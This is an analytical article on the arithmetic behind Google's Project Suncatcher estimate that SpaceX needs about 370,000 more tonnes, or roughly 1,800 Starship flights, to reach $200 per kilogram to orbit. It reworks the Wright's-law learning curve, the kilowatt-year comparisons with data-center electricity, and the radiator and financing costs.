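# Google's launch-cost arithmetic for data centers in space

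## What Google estimated and what the figure means

An orbital data center is a group of satellites that carry AI chips and run them on solar power. Nobody has yet built a large one. Google announced a research project on the idea, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. Part of the research dealt with how far launch prices would have to fall and when they might fall that far. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) took $200 per kilogram as the target price and calculated that SpaceX, by far the leading launch company, could get below it by about 2035. To get there, SpaceX would have to put about 370,000 more tonnes into orbit. That would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, the very large rocket SpaceX is now testing, if each flight carried 200 tonnes.

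The 370,000 tonnes is everything SpaceX would launch, including its own internet satellites, other companies' satellites and government payloads. Makers of solar panels have cut their prices by a fairly steady percentage each time their total output doubled, and the Google team assumes that SpaceX can keep doing the same with launches as it gains experience. The figure is therefore how much SpaceX must launch before launches become cheap. None of the cargo has to be a data center, though the team suggests that AI satellites could supply some of the demand.

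A single data center would weigh far less than 370,000 tonnes. The technology commentator Harper (2026), in *The $200/kg Threshold*, estimates about 4,140 tonnes for an orbital facility with 100 megawatts of useful computing power, with a range from roughly 2,100 tonnes for a very light design to 7,800 for a heavy one. At 200 tonnes a flight, his middle case needs 21 Starships. His weights are engineering guesses for a machine that does not exist, but the middle estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly ninety for one data center to need 1,800 launches.

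### From a preprint to a headline

Google released the paper as a preprint in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026, by Harper's dating. In the revised version, Google calculates that launching an additional 370,000 tonnes would take about 1,800 Starship launches, an average of about 180 a year, though the pace would be slower at first in practice.

Google's first test satellite went into orbit on 1 October 2026, and within a day the figure of 1,800 launches appeared in French, Portuguese and German headlines. Fraga (2026), in *Google calcula 1.800 lançamentos da Starship para viabilizar data centers no espaço*, wrote that Google estimated it would take 1,800 launches to make data centers in orbit viable. Rahmoune (2026), in *Data centers dans l'espace*, wrote that Starship would have to take off 1,800 times before the project could work, but also that Google would wait for SpaceX to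 build up experience with the rocket, which is closer to what the paper says. *Googles Rechenzentren im All* (2026) was headlined as an explanation of why 1,800 launches are necessary, and someone who read only the headline could easily think that all 1,800 rockets would carry servers.

Harper had set out the number before the launch, in an analysis that closed on 4 September. A week before the launch, *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026) introduced the project to the public with an account of hardware testing and chip cooling. Travis Beals, who leads the project, also spoke to NPR for *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), which appeared on launch day and did not include a launch count. The journalists who wrote about the satellite most likely found the figure in the paper, where it had been for months.

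The Google team describes its analysis of launch prices as a high-level evaluation of whether launch costs could affect the proposal, and warns that it "does not constitute a full economic analysis". The team never wrote that orbital data centers become viable at the 1,800th launch, so even the more careful headlines claim too much. The estimated price falls gradually as launches accumulate, with no threshold at 1,800. With 104,000 tonnes instead of 370,000, a cut of 72%, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues still expect a price of about $300 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which they regard as low enough to matter.

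Google's staff have spoken more cautiously since the launch than the headlines suggest. Beals told NPR that he thinks computing in space will take more than five years to become cheaper. Weeks later Amanda Peterson Corio, the company's head of data center energy, said that data centers in space cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth, as The Information's *Google Energy Chief* and TechRadar's *Just a moonshot* both reported. Her remark and the paper can both be right, because the paper's comparison assumes a launch price that no company yet offers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, is far more hopeful. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his January 2026 forecast that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

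### What Project Suncatcher would put in orbit

Google's design uses many fairly small satellites instead of one giant station, which humans or robots would have to assemble in orbit. Each satellite would carry tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for its own data centers. The satellites would pass data to one another by laser.

The most unusual feature of the plan is how close together the satellites fly, which is due to the lasers that link them. Chips that work jointly on one AI model exchange large amounts of data, and the Google team plans for about 10 terabits per second on each link between satellites. Commercial laser links in orbit carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, at most a hundredth of that. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and over long distances the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance, so the plan keeps the satellites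 close. In the worked example by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 81 satellites orbit at an altitude of 650 km in a cluster with a 1 km radius, and the distance between neighbors varies from about 100 to 200 meters. The team has sent 800 gigabits per second each way over a short open-air path in a laboratory bench test.

The cluster would fly in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit that follows the line between day and night, so the satellites are in sunlight almost all the time. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of the orbit once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun. A solar panel there receives up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on the ground. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1.361 kilowatts per square meter, or about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square meter over a year of constant sunlight. The comparison implies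 that the panel on Earth receives about an eighth of that, or 1,500 kilowatt-hours per square meter.

Chips are exposed to more radiation in space than on the ground, so the team tested one of Google's TPUs with a proton beam. It estimates that a chip in this orbit would receive about 750 rad over five years behind substantial shielding. The chip's memory began to malfunction at around 2,000 rad, but the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested. Single particles can also cause brief errors, which are probably tolerable when a model is answering questions, but their effect on training is less well understood. The cost calculation uses the same five-year life and spreads the launch cost over those years.

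The satellite launched on 1 October 2026 tests a small part of this. Google built it with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit, and it flew on Transporter-18, a SpaceX mission shared by many small satellites (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The rocket was a Falcon 9 from Vandenberg Space Force Base (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The prototype is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, which run a version of Gemma, one of Google's openly available AI models. They answer simple queries for 15 minutes at a time, then have to stop and cool down. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite relies on pipes and radiators that give it off as infrared light. Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest components on board. This is a drawback because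 the project's economics depend on weight, and a satellite that computes around the clock will need better radiators.

At the end of October, Beals (2026) reported the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit, in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. This was a first only for TPUs, because the startup Starcloud had launched an Nvidia H100, a standard data center chip, in November 2025 and run a Google model on it. Google hopes to operate the prototype for about a year and plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them. Good results would strengthen the case that the chips can work in space but would provide no evidence about whether a kilogram can reach orbit for $200.

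### Starship, prices and kilowatts

Starship has two stages, a booster and an upper stage, and SpaceX intends to recover and refly both. With its current main rocket, the Falcon 9, the company recovers the booster but loses the upper stage on every flight. By 4 September 2026 Starship had made 13 test flights, by Harper's count, but SpaceX had not yet shown routine delivery of commercial payloads or reuse of both stages. The 200 tonnes per flight is a design target for a future version, V4. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus gives a target of 100 tonnes for V3. At 100 tonnes per flight, the same 370,000 tonnes would take 3,700 launches, so Google's tonnage figure is more reliable than its launch count.

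All launch figures here are for low Earth orbit (LEO), which extends up to about 2,000 km above the Earth. Launch price is what a customer pays per kilogram delivered there, and launch cost is what the launch company itself spends. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates of SpaceX's margin that run up to 75% of the price. At 75%, the customer pays four dollars for every dollar the company spends. They separately estimate from Starship's published specifications that the launch cost could drop to $60 per kilogram or less if SpaceX flies each component ten times. With a 75% margin, the customer would pay about $240 per kilogram. The forecast involving 1,800 launches is a forecast of price, so the $60 cost is comparable with it only after adding the margin.

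The price per kilogram depends on how it is calculated. A common method is to divide a rocket's advertised price by the most it can lift, and Harper gets about $3,170 per kilogram for the Falcon 9 this way. But the owner of a small satellite buys a place on a shared flight, as Google did for its prototype. SpaceX's list price for that starts at $350,000 for 50 kg, or $7,000 per kilogram, which is 35 times the target.

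The $200 target that Google compared with a data center's electricity bill comes from older work on satellites that would collect solar power and beam it down to Earth. Studies of such schemes put the threshold of viability at $500 per kilogram delivered to geostationary transfer orbit, an elongated orbit used to reach much greater altitudes. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy can carry only about 40% as much there as to LEO, so $500 per kilogram to transfer orbit is equivalent to about $200 per kilogram to LEO. The Google team adds that SpaceX and others often name the same $200 as the price below which launch might stop being the main obstacle to ambitious projects.

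That comparison needs a common unit, the kilowatt-year. A kilowatt is a rate of supply, and a kilowatt-year is the energy that one kilowatt supplies over a year, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $876. A satellite whose panels produce 28 kilowatts for five years supplies 140 kilowatt-years. A data center on Earth pays for power as it uses it, but a satellite's owner pays for the launch at the start, so the launch bill has to be divided by the kilowatt-years supplied before the two costs can be compared. The size of the launch bill depends on the satellite's mass per kilowatt, the kilograms of satellite for each kilowatt that its solar panels produce.

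The terrestrial figure also needs to be corrected for power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. At a PUE of 1.4, the operator pays for 1.4 kilowatts for every kilowatt of computing, with the extra 0.4 going to cooling and other overhead.

With these terms, Google's reasoning runs in four steps.

1. Start with the launch price per kilogram. The paper takes $3,600 as the current figure, based on a reusable Falcon 9, and $200 as the figure to test.
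2. Turn it into a price per kilowatt-year: multiply by the satellite's mass, then divide by its power and its years of service. Google calls the result the launched power price. For a satellite like the Starlink v2 mini, which SpaceX uses for its internet service, it comes to about $810 at $200 per kilogram.
3. Compare that with electricity. Data centers in the United States spend roughly $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt-year, and $810 lies inside that range. The launch price at which an orbital cost equals the terrestrial cost it is compared with is the break-even launch price. Google's comparison sets launch against electricity and leaves out the chips, the buildings and the price of making the satellite.
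4. Work out how many launches would bring the price down to $200. Here the team uses a learning rate, the percentage by which price falls each time cumulative launched mass doubles, and cumulative launched mass is all the payload SpaceX has put into orbit since its first success. SpaceX's past prices suggest a rate of about 20%. Continuing at that rate takes 370,000 more tonnes, which the team divides by 200 and rounds to 1,800 flights. If the price reached $200 by some other route, through competition for example, the comparison with electricity would stand exactly as before and the 1,800 would drop out.

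## From dollars per kilogram to dollars per kilowatt-year

Google's conversion from the price of launch to the price of power comes down to one formula:

launched power price = launch price × mass ÷ (power × lifetime)

The mass is that of the whole satellite, including its structure, engines and antennas as well as its panels.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the Starlink v2 mini as their main example because it belongs to the largest constellation in orbit. SpaceX has published the satellite's mass, 575 kg in its lighter version, but not its power. The team therefore estimated the power from the size of the solar panels, which outside observers put at about 105 square meters, partly from how brightly the satellites shine. It assumed that solar cells cover 90% of that area and turn 22% of the sunlight into electricity:

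105 m² × 0.9 × 0.22 × 1.361 kW/m² ≈ 28 kW

At $200 per kilogram, launching 575 kg costs $115,000. Dividing that by the satellite's 140 kilowatt-years gives a launched power price of about $820 per kilowatt-year. Google gets $810 because it did not round the power first. At $3,600 per kilogram, the same launch costs $2.07 million and the launched power price is $14,700 per kilowatt-year, about five times Google's highest estimate of what a US data center pays for electricity.

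Only two properties of the satellite matter here, its lifetime and its mass per kilowatt. The v2 mini weighs about 20 kg for each kilowatt its panels produce. For any design launched at $200 per kilogram and used for five years, each kilogram per kilowatt adds $40 to the price of a kilowatt-year.

Google did the same calculation for three other communications satellites. It does not give break-even launch prices, but they can be worked out from its numbers by dividing what a data center pays for electricity per kilowatt-year by the satellite's launched power price, then multiplying by $200. The last column uses Google's range of $570 to $3,000 for electricity.

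| Satellite | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) | Life (years) | Mass per kW (kg) | $/kW-year at $3,600/kg | $/kW-year at $200/kg | Break-even launch price ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 575 | 28 | 5 | 20 | 14,700 | 810 | 140–740 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 | 7 | 5 | 37 | 26,600 | 1,470 | 80–410 |
| OneWeb | 150 | 0.8 | 5 | 188 | 135,800 | 7,500 | 15–80 |
| Iridium | 860 | 2 | 12.5 | 430 | 124,600 | 6,900 | 17–87 |

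The most expensive satellite in the table costs nine times as much to launch per kilowatt-year as the cheapest. Iridium is the heaviest for its power but costs slightly less than OneWeb because it lasts two and a half times as long. The Google team attributes the spread partly to the satellites' different jobs. OneWeb's designers had little reason to give it large panels, so its $7,500 is a poor guide to the launch cost of an AI satellite, which is built to generate and use power. But the older Starlink costs 80% more per kilowatt-year than the newer one, even though both come from the same company and do the same job. Google's claim that launch could cost about as much as electricity is based on the satellite that is lightest for its power.

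The $810 figure also depends on nearly constant sunlight. The panels produce 28 kW only while they face the Sun, and a Starlink satellite spends part of most orbits in the Earth's shadow. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev 2026), an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the sunlit share of an orbit between 60% and 98%, depending on the orbit. At 60%, the $810 would become $1,350. Google's dawn-dusk orbit is near the top of that range, so the assumption is reasonable for the planned satellites, though not for the real v2 mini. The planned satellites would also need less battery than a Starlink, which would save some weight.

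### What a data center pays for electricity

The terrestrial figure is the price of electricity times the hours in a year times the PUE. Google takes prices of $0.06 to $0.25 per kilowatt-hour and PUEs of 1.09 to 1.4:

$0.06 × 8,760 × 1.09 ≈ $570

$0.25 × 8,760 × 1.4 ≈ $3,070, which Google rounds to $3,000

Most of this fivefold range comes from the price of electricity, which varies by a factor of four, while PUE varies by less than a third. The price range also has weaker support. The Google team cites a report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a Google Cloud post for its PUE figures, but takes the price range from a 2025 blog post on the site of Nlyte, which sells data center software.

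Each cent per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity costs a data center between $95 and $123 per kilowatt-year, depending on its PUE. Launching a v2 mini at $200 per kilogram costs the same as electricity at 6.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for an operator with a PUE of 1.4, or 8.5 cents for one with a PUE of 1.09. If the operator pays more than that for electricity, launch would cost less. At $300 per kilogram, the launched power price is about $1,200 per kilowatt-year, and the break-even electricity prices are roughly 10 and 13 cents.

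I would not put much weight on the top of Google's range.

A company planning a very large data center can choose where to build it, and few would pick a site where power costs 25 cents, so orbit has to compete with the cheap sites. But the tariff can understate what power is worth, because in some places a new data center cannot get a connection at any price. Turyshev cites projections in which US data centers' electricity use rises from 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 325 and 580 in 2028, adding 17 to 46 gigawatts of average load. He argues that the limit is often how quickly utilities can add and connect that much supply. A company facing years of delay might accept a launched power price well above the local tariff.

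### Where the $200 threshold came from

Google did not derive $200 from any of these electricity prices. In the break-even column, a v2 mini matches the cheapest electricity at a launch price of $140 per kilogram and the most expensive at $740, and none of the break-even prices is $200.

The number comes from studies of solar power satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite two of these, a 2024 NASA report and a 2023 paper by B. Kruft. Converting the limit of $500 per kilogram to transfer orbit into $200 to LEO assumes that a launch costs the same whichever orbit the rocket goes to. The result also depends on the rocket. If a rocket could carry only 20% as much to transfer orbit as to LEO, instead of the Falcon Heavy's 40%, $500 would correspond to $100 per kilogram to LEO.

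Solar power satellites and AI satellites also do different jobs, so a launch-cost threshold for one is at best a rough guide to the other. A solar power satellite loses some of its energy on the way to the ground, and its owner has to sell the rest as ordinary electricity. An AI satellite has the advantage of using its power on board, but it has to carry chips and get rid of their heat.

The Google team says SpaceX and others often name the same $200 figure, citing a 2011 journal article, a 2024 conference paper and a 2024 commentary from an Australian think tank. It seems fair to treat $200 as a convenient round number that several people have found plausible.

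### What radiators add

A communications satellite has no AI chips to cool. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which an AI satellite has to radiate away. The heat that leaves each square meter of radiator is

emissivity × view factor × σ × T⁴

where emissivity measures how well the surface radiates, the view factor allows for anything that blocks its view of empty space, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. With an emissivity of 0.9, a view factor of 0.85 and a temperature of 350 K (77 °C), Turyshev gets 651 watts per square meter, so a megawatt of heat needs about 1,500 square meters. A real radiator needs to be larger, since it also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth and has to cool the rest of the satellite. His base case has 2,500 square meters for a megawatt of computing, or 2.5 for each kilowatt.

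Radiators in his survey weigh 2 to 10 kg per square meter, including supports and puncture protection, or 5 to 25 kg per kilowatt. Adding this to the v2 mini's 20 kg per kilowatt would raise its launched power price from $810 to between $1,000 and $1,800. This estimate is rough because the v2 mini already has some cooling and carries antennas that an AI satellite could do without, and because it leaves out the weight of the chips.

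Raising the radiator's temperature from 350 K to 400 K would cut its area by 41%, because the heat given off rises with the fourth power of the temperature. But the chips are always hotter than the radiator that cools them, and 350 K is already 77 °C, so there is little room to raise it before the chips become inefficient or wear out early.

Turyshev's total is higher than the v2 mini's. He finds 29.4 kg per kilowatt for panels, batteries and radiators, and 34 to 59 once he includes structure, propulsion, communications, shielding and the packaging of the chips. A sample cluster of 20 computing satellites, each with 100 kW, comes to about 49 kg per kilowatt. *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 as a representative value, but takes it from Turyshev. Harper's estimate is a better check. His middle case of 4,140 tonnes for 100 megawatts is 41 kg per kilowatt.

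SpaceX's design is far lighter. The company presented an AI satellite called AI1 in June 2026, and its *STARMIND* page lists 150 kW of computing at peak, 120 kW on average and 70 kW per ton. TechSpot (2026) reports that Elon Musk compared the satellite with a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draws 140 kW. The specifications give no total mass, but if the 70 kW per ton refers to peak power, the satellite weighs about 2.1 tonnes, including radiators. That is 14 kg per kilowatt of peak computing, or 18 kg per kilowatt of average computing. At $200 per kilogram, launching AI1 would cost about $710 per kilowatt-year of average computing, less than Google's figure for a satellite with no AI chips.

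The first check on that claim is the radiator, which has an area of 110 square meters according to *SpaceX AI Constellation*, a forum post that reproduces the company's specifications. To reject 150 kW, each square meter would have to give off nearly 1,400 watts, which by Turyshev's formula requires a temperature of about 420 K, or 148 °C. No ordinary chip could run behind a radiator that hot. But if the 110 square meters is the size of the panels and they radiate from both faces, the temperature drops to about 354 K at peak and 335 K on average, before counting any absorbed heat. The radiator looks feasible under that interpretation.

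The weight is harder to accept. In Turyshev's survey, solar arrays on existing spacecraft produce 30 to 165 watts per kilogram. At those values, a 150 kW array would weigh 0.9 to 5 tonnes, and the radiator would weigh another 0.2 to 1.1 tonnes. If both are at the low end of these ranges, about a tonne remains for the chips, structure, propulsion, lasers and everything else. AI1 is therefore possible on paper if SpaceX's panels are close to the lightest that anyone has flown. The figure of 70 kW per ton remains a target until the company starts deploying AI satellites, which it hopes to do in late 2027.

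### From panel output to computing

Google's two figures measure slightly different things. The ground figure accounts for PUE, so it includes all the electricity needed to supply a kilowatt of computing. The orbital figure is based on a kilowatt at the solar panels, without deducting the power used by the satellite's other systems.

In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list avionics, pointing, storage, radios and heaters among the systems that share the panels' power with the processors. Their measurements from BUPT-1, a Chinese research satellite, showed that both energy and heat limited how much computing it could do. Heat has also limited Google's prototype, which pauses to cool down.

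AI1 is a rough guide to the size of the correction. Quartz (2026) reports that AI1's panels can supply 150 kW and its chips use an average of 120 kW, a ratio of 1.25. On average, a fifth of the panels' output doesn't reach the chips, even though SpaceX says cooling takes a tenth as much power in space as on the ground. Applying the same ratio to the v2 mini raises $810 to about $1,010 per kilowatt-year of computing.

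The panels may also yield slightly less power than Google assumed. Its inputs imply 269 watts per square meter, while SpaceX gives 250 for AI1, or 7% less. The figures are close, considering that Google's estimate started from the brightness of satellites in the night sky. Aging can reduce output more. Turyshev expects panels to end their service with 75% to 95% of their original output, so a satellite that must fully power its chips in its last year needs extra panel area at launch. He allows 5,640 square meters for a megawatt of computing, or 177 watts of computing per square meter, which would put the v2 mini at about $1,230 per kilowatt-year.

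### Paying for power in advance

Google divides the launch bill evenly over five years without adding interest, although a satellite's owner has to finance the whole bill at the start.

To repay a sum over n years at an interest rate r, the owner has to pay this fraction of it each year:

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

At 10% interest over five years, the fraction is 0.264, compared with 0.2 without interest. At $200 per kilogram, launching a v2 mini costs about $4,050 per kilowatt, so the yearly cost per kilowatt is about $1,070 instead of $810. The break-even launch price falls by a quarter, from $140–740 per kilogram to about $105–560.

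The table below applies the same interest to designs that include chips and radiators. It counts only the kilowatts used for computing, so its figures need no further correction for the satellite's other systems.

| Design | Mass per kW of computing (kg) | $/kW-year at $200/kg | With 10% interest | Break-even launch price with interest ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI1, average power | 18 | 710 | 940 | 120–640 |
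| Turyshev, lightest | 34 | 1,360 | 1,790 | 64–330 |
| Turyshev, sample cluster | 49 | 1,960 | 2,590 | 44–230 |
| Turyshev, heaviest | 59 | 2,360 | 3,110 | 37–190 |

All but the heaviest design stay within Google's range of $570 to $3,000, which is consistent with its statement that the two costs could be roughly comparable. But costs within that range differ widely. AI1's launch cost would match the cost of electricity at about 8 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the launch cost of Turyshev's sample cluster would match it only at 21 to 27 cents. Whether $200 per kilogram is cheap enough depends mostly on whether SpaceX or Google can build something close to AI1.

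Idle chips make the comparison worse for orbit. A data center on Earth that runs at half load pays roughly half as much for electricity, while a satellite's launch cost stays the same however little it computes. Broken chips have a similar effect. On Earth a technician replaces them, but in orbit the simplest remedy, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out, is to launch spares at the start, which adds weight.

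### What the electricity price already includes

Part of what a data center pays for a kilowatt-hour covers the cost of building the power plant and the grid. Google's launched power price includes the cost of launching the solar panels but not of buying them, even though the panels are the power plant in orbit. The satellite's owner would also have to recover the panels' purchase cost within the satellite's five years, whereas the owner of a plant on the ground can spread construction costs over decades.

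The team leaves out chips because both kinds of data center need them, and infrastructure and buildings because it regards them as separate from power. By that reasoning, the panels, which supply power, belong in the comparison. Every $1,000 spent on panels for a kilowatt of computing would add $200 per kilowatt-year over five years, or $264 with interest at 10%.

Google also makes an error in the other direction by counting the launch of the entire satellite as a cost of power, including the chips, the structure and the laser links, which on the ground would count as equipment or buildings. In Turyshev's sample cluster, panels, batteries and radiators make up 29 of the 49 kg per kilowatt, and the remaining 20 kg has little to do with supplying power or removing heat. Launching those 20 kg at $200 per kilogram costs $4,000, or $800 per kilowatt-year over five years. Buying panels at $4,000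 per kilowatt and using them for five years would cost the same. Google's comparison therefore understates the cost of power in orbit if space-grade panels cost more than $4,000 per kilowatt, and overstates it if they cost less.

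## How 370,000 tonnes and 1,800 launches were calculated

Google's estimate of how much SpaceX must launch comes from Wright's law, a rule about manufacturing costs that is ninety years old. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, noticed that the cost of building an airplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a study of how to divide investment among competing technologies, names the rule after him and writes it as a power law. With launched mass in place of airplanes, the formula is

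P = P₀ × (M ÷ M₀)^(−b)

where P₀ is the price when cumulative launched mass was M₀, and P is the price once it has grown to M. The exponent b comes from the learning rate:

b = −log₂(1 − learning rate)

At a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.322. Doubling the total mass launched multiplies the price by 2^(−0.322), which is 0.8, and doubling it again cuts the price by another 20%. Each cut therefore requires launching twice as much mass as the one before. The next 20% cut takes another 400 tonnes for a company that has launched 400, but another 100,000 tonnes for one that has launched 100,000.

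The usual argument for the rule, set out in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), is that cumulative production measures experience, and companies with more experience improve their technology, which cuts costs. This explains why costs should fall as output grows, but not why they should fall by the same percentage with each doubling. The constant percentage is a further hypothesis, and Google's calculation depends on it because the team extends the curve through almost ten doublings beyond the last price it uses.

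Solar panels are the usual precedent because their record is so long. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a learning rate of about 20% lasting more than 40 years, and they also mention shipbuilding and aerospace. Solar power shows that a steady rate can last for decades in mass production. It is less useful for judging whether SpaceX will manage the same, because many competing companies make solar panels in enormous numbers of nearly identical units, while Google's launch curve follows one company through three rockets.

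### From $1,800 to $200 per kilogram

SpaceX first reached orbit in 2008 with Falcon 1, a rocket for small satellites. Its launch price then was at least $30,000 per kilogram, adjusted for inflation. By the time SpaceX introduced Falcon Heavy in 2018, it had launched about 400 tonnes and its lowest price was about $1,800 per kilogram. The Google team estimates a learning rate of about 20% from this history and projects prices forward from Falcon Heavy at that rate.

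Going from $1,800 to $200 is a ninefold reduction, so the calculation runs:

M ÷ M₀ = 9^(1 ÷ 0.322) ≈ 920

400 t × 920 = 368,000 t

368,000 t ÷ 200 t per flight = 1,840 flights

Google rounds the results to 370,000 tonnes and 1,800 flights. Spread over the ten years from 2025 to 2035, 1,840 flights would average 184 a year, hence the figure of about 180. If the flights started in 2027 and ended by the close of 2035, the average would be 204.

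The $300 case works the same way. The price has to fall sixfold, which takes 261 times the starting mass, or 104,500 tonnes. Subtracting the 400 tonnes already launched leaves about 104,000, the figure Google gives. At 200 tonnes per flight, that is 520 flights. These inputs reproduce both published tonnages, so they are almost certainly the ones the team used.

The table follows Google's curve from Falcon Heavy to the target. The last column shows how many Starship flights it would take to launch all the mass after the first 400 tonnes.

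| Doublings since Falcon Heavy's introduction | Cumulative launched mass (t) | Price ($/kg) | Equivalent Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,150 | 6 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 740 | 30 |
| 6 | 25,600 | 470 | 130 |
| 8 | 102,400 | 300 | 510 |
| 9 | 204,800 | 240 | 1,020 |
| 9.85 | 368,000 | 200 | 1,840 |

Most of the price reduction on this curve comes early. The equivalent of 130 Starship flights would cut the price by almost three-quarters. The fall from $250 to $200 is one 20% step, so it requires the total mass launched to double, from 184,000 to 368,000 tonnes, which takes half of the 1,800 flights.

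The required number of launches depends heavily on the target price. An operator who could accept $250 per kilogram would need SpaceX to fly about 920 Starship launches instead of 1,840. As the previous section showed, the break-even launch price for an AI satellite could be anywhere from under $50 to over $600 per kilogram, depending on its design and the local price of electricity. At a 20% learning rate, halving the target price multiplies the required mass by 8.6, so a satellite that needed a price of $100 per kilogram would have to wait until more than 3 million tonnes had been launched.

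### Changing the learning rate and the payload

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that learning curve estimates are "highly sensitive to input assumptions", such as the source of the price data and the rocket the curve starts with. They add that a variety of choices all give rates of about 18% to 24%. Even small differences in the rate compound, because it applies at every doubling.

| Learning rate | b | Additional mass to reach $200/kg (t) | Flights at 200 t | Flights at 100 t |
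|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.234 | 4.7 million | 23,500 | 47,000 |
| 18% | 0.286 | 861,000 | 4,300 | 8,600 |
| 20% | 0.322 | 368,000 | 1,840 | 3,680 |
| 22% | 0.358 | 183,000 | 920 | 1,830 |
| 24% | 0.396 | 102,000 | 510 | 1,020 |

Within Google's range of learning rates, the number of 200-tonne flights needed varies from about 510 at 24% to 4,300 at 18%. SpaceX would need to average about 50 Starship flights a year for ten years at 24%, and 430 a year at 18%. The $300 target takes between 180 and 1,040 flights. The 15% row is outside Google's range, but it shows how quickly the requirement grows if learning is a little slower than the team expects.

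The range is hard to narrow because it draws on so little of SpaceX's history. At a 20% learning rate, a fall from $30,000 to $1,800 takes 12.6 doublings, which implies a starting mass of 64 kg if the total is 400 tonnes. A starting mass of 200 kg would raise the learning rate to about 23%. Adding 136 kg to the first payload is therefore enough to cut Google's 368,000-tonne result by more than half.

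About two-thirds of the 12.6 doublings fall below 23 tonnes, the most that a single Falcon 9 can lift. The measured rate therefore mostly describes the change from a very small rocket to a medium-sized one. It is much weaker evidence of how prices change when a company that already launches hundreds of tonnes a year launches more.

The last column of the table uses Starship V3's 100-tonne payload, but it still assumes full rockets, and rockets rarely fly full. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company had launched about 7,400 tonnes on about 650 flights by 31 March 2026. The average was 11.4 tonnes per flight, about half the Falcon 9's maximum of 23 tonnes. Part of this gap will not apply to Starship, because a Falcon 9 can lift 23 tonnes only if SpaceX does not recover the booster, while Starship's payload targets assume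 that both stages return. But any rocket can carry less to the higher orbits some customers need, and some satellites fill the cargo space before they reach the weight limit. If Starship averaged 150 tonnes instead of 200, Google's 368,000 tonnes would take about 2,450 flights.

### Where the curve starts

The starting point affects the answer far more than the payload does. Google pairs Falcon Heavy's price with the 400 tonnes that SpaceX had launched by 2018. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had launched 18.5 times as much.

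Under Wright's law, the price falls by a fixed percentage each time the total mass launched doubles. Going from 400 to 7,400 tonnes takes 4.2 doublings, out of the 9.8 needed to bring the price from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram. The extra 7,000 tonnes SpaceX has launched are therefore only 2% of 370,000 but account for 43% of the doublings in Google's projection. If the price had followed the curve, it would have been about $700 per kilogram in March 2026, but Google's own figure for the current price, based on the Falcon 9, is $3,600.

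The table below repeats the calculation from March 2026, with the same 20% learning rate. One row assumes a starting price of $1,800, and the other assumes $3,600.

| Starting point | Mass already launched (t) | Starting price ($/kg) | Additional mass to reach $200/kg (t) | Flights at 200 t | Price after 370,000 t more ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy's introduction, as in Google's calculation | 400 | 1,800 | 368,000 | 1,840 | 200 |
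| March 2026, Falcon Heavy price | 7,400 | 1,800 | 6.8 million | 34,000 | 510 |
| March 2026, Falcon 9 price | 7,400 | 3,600 | 59 million | 290,000 | 1,020 |

At 180 a year, 290,000 flights would take 1,600 years, and some other change would make the curve irrelevant long before then, so the figure is not a forecast. The last column is more useful. Starting from today's mass, the launches in Google's scenario would lower the price to between $510 and $1,020 per kilogram. For a satellite like the Starlink v2 mini, the launched power price would then be about $2,100 to $4,100 per kilowatt-year, compared with the $570 to $3,000 that Google gives for electricity.

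For 370,000 tonnes to be enough starting from today's price, SpaceX would have to cut its price by much more with each doubling of total mass launched than it has in the past. The cut would have to be 32% starting from $1,800 per kilogram, or 40% starting from $3,600. Both rates are well above Google's range.

Moving the starting point also changes the learning rate. If the lowest price was still $1,800 after 7,400 tonnes, the average rate since Falcon 1 drops from 20% to about 15%, which raises the required mass further.

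*How to Solve Big Problems* (2022), a comparison of SpaceX's rockets with NASA's, puts Falcon Heavy at $1,400 per kilogram, which is probably Google's starting price in an earlier year's dollars. US consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter between 2018 and 2025, which would turn $1,400 into roughly $1,800. Starting at $1,400 and 400 tonnes, SpaceX would need to launch only 168,000 more tonnes, or 840 flights, to reach $200 per kilogram. But the $200 target would also have to be lowered to match the earlier dollars, and that would undo most of the reduction in tonnage and flights.

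### Is Falcon Heavy a reasonable place to start?

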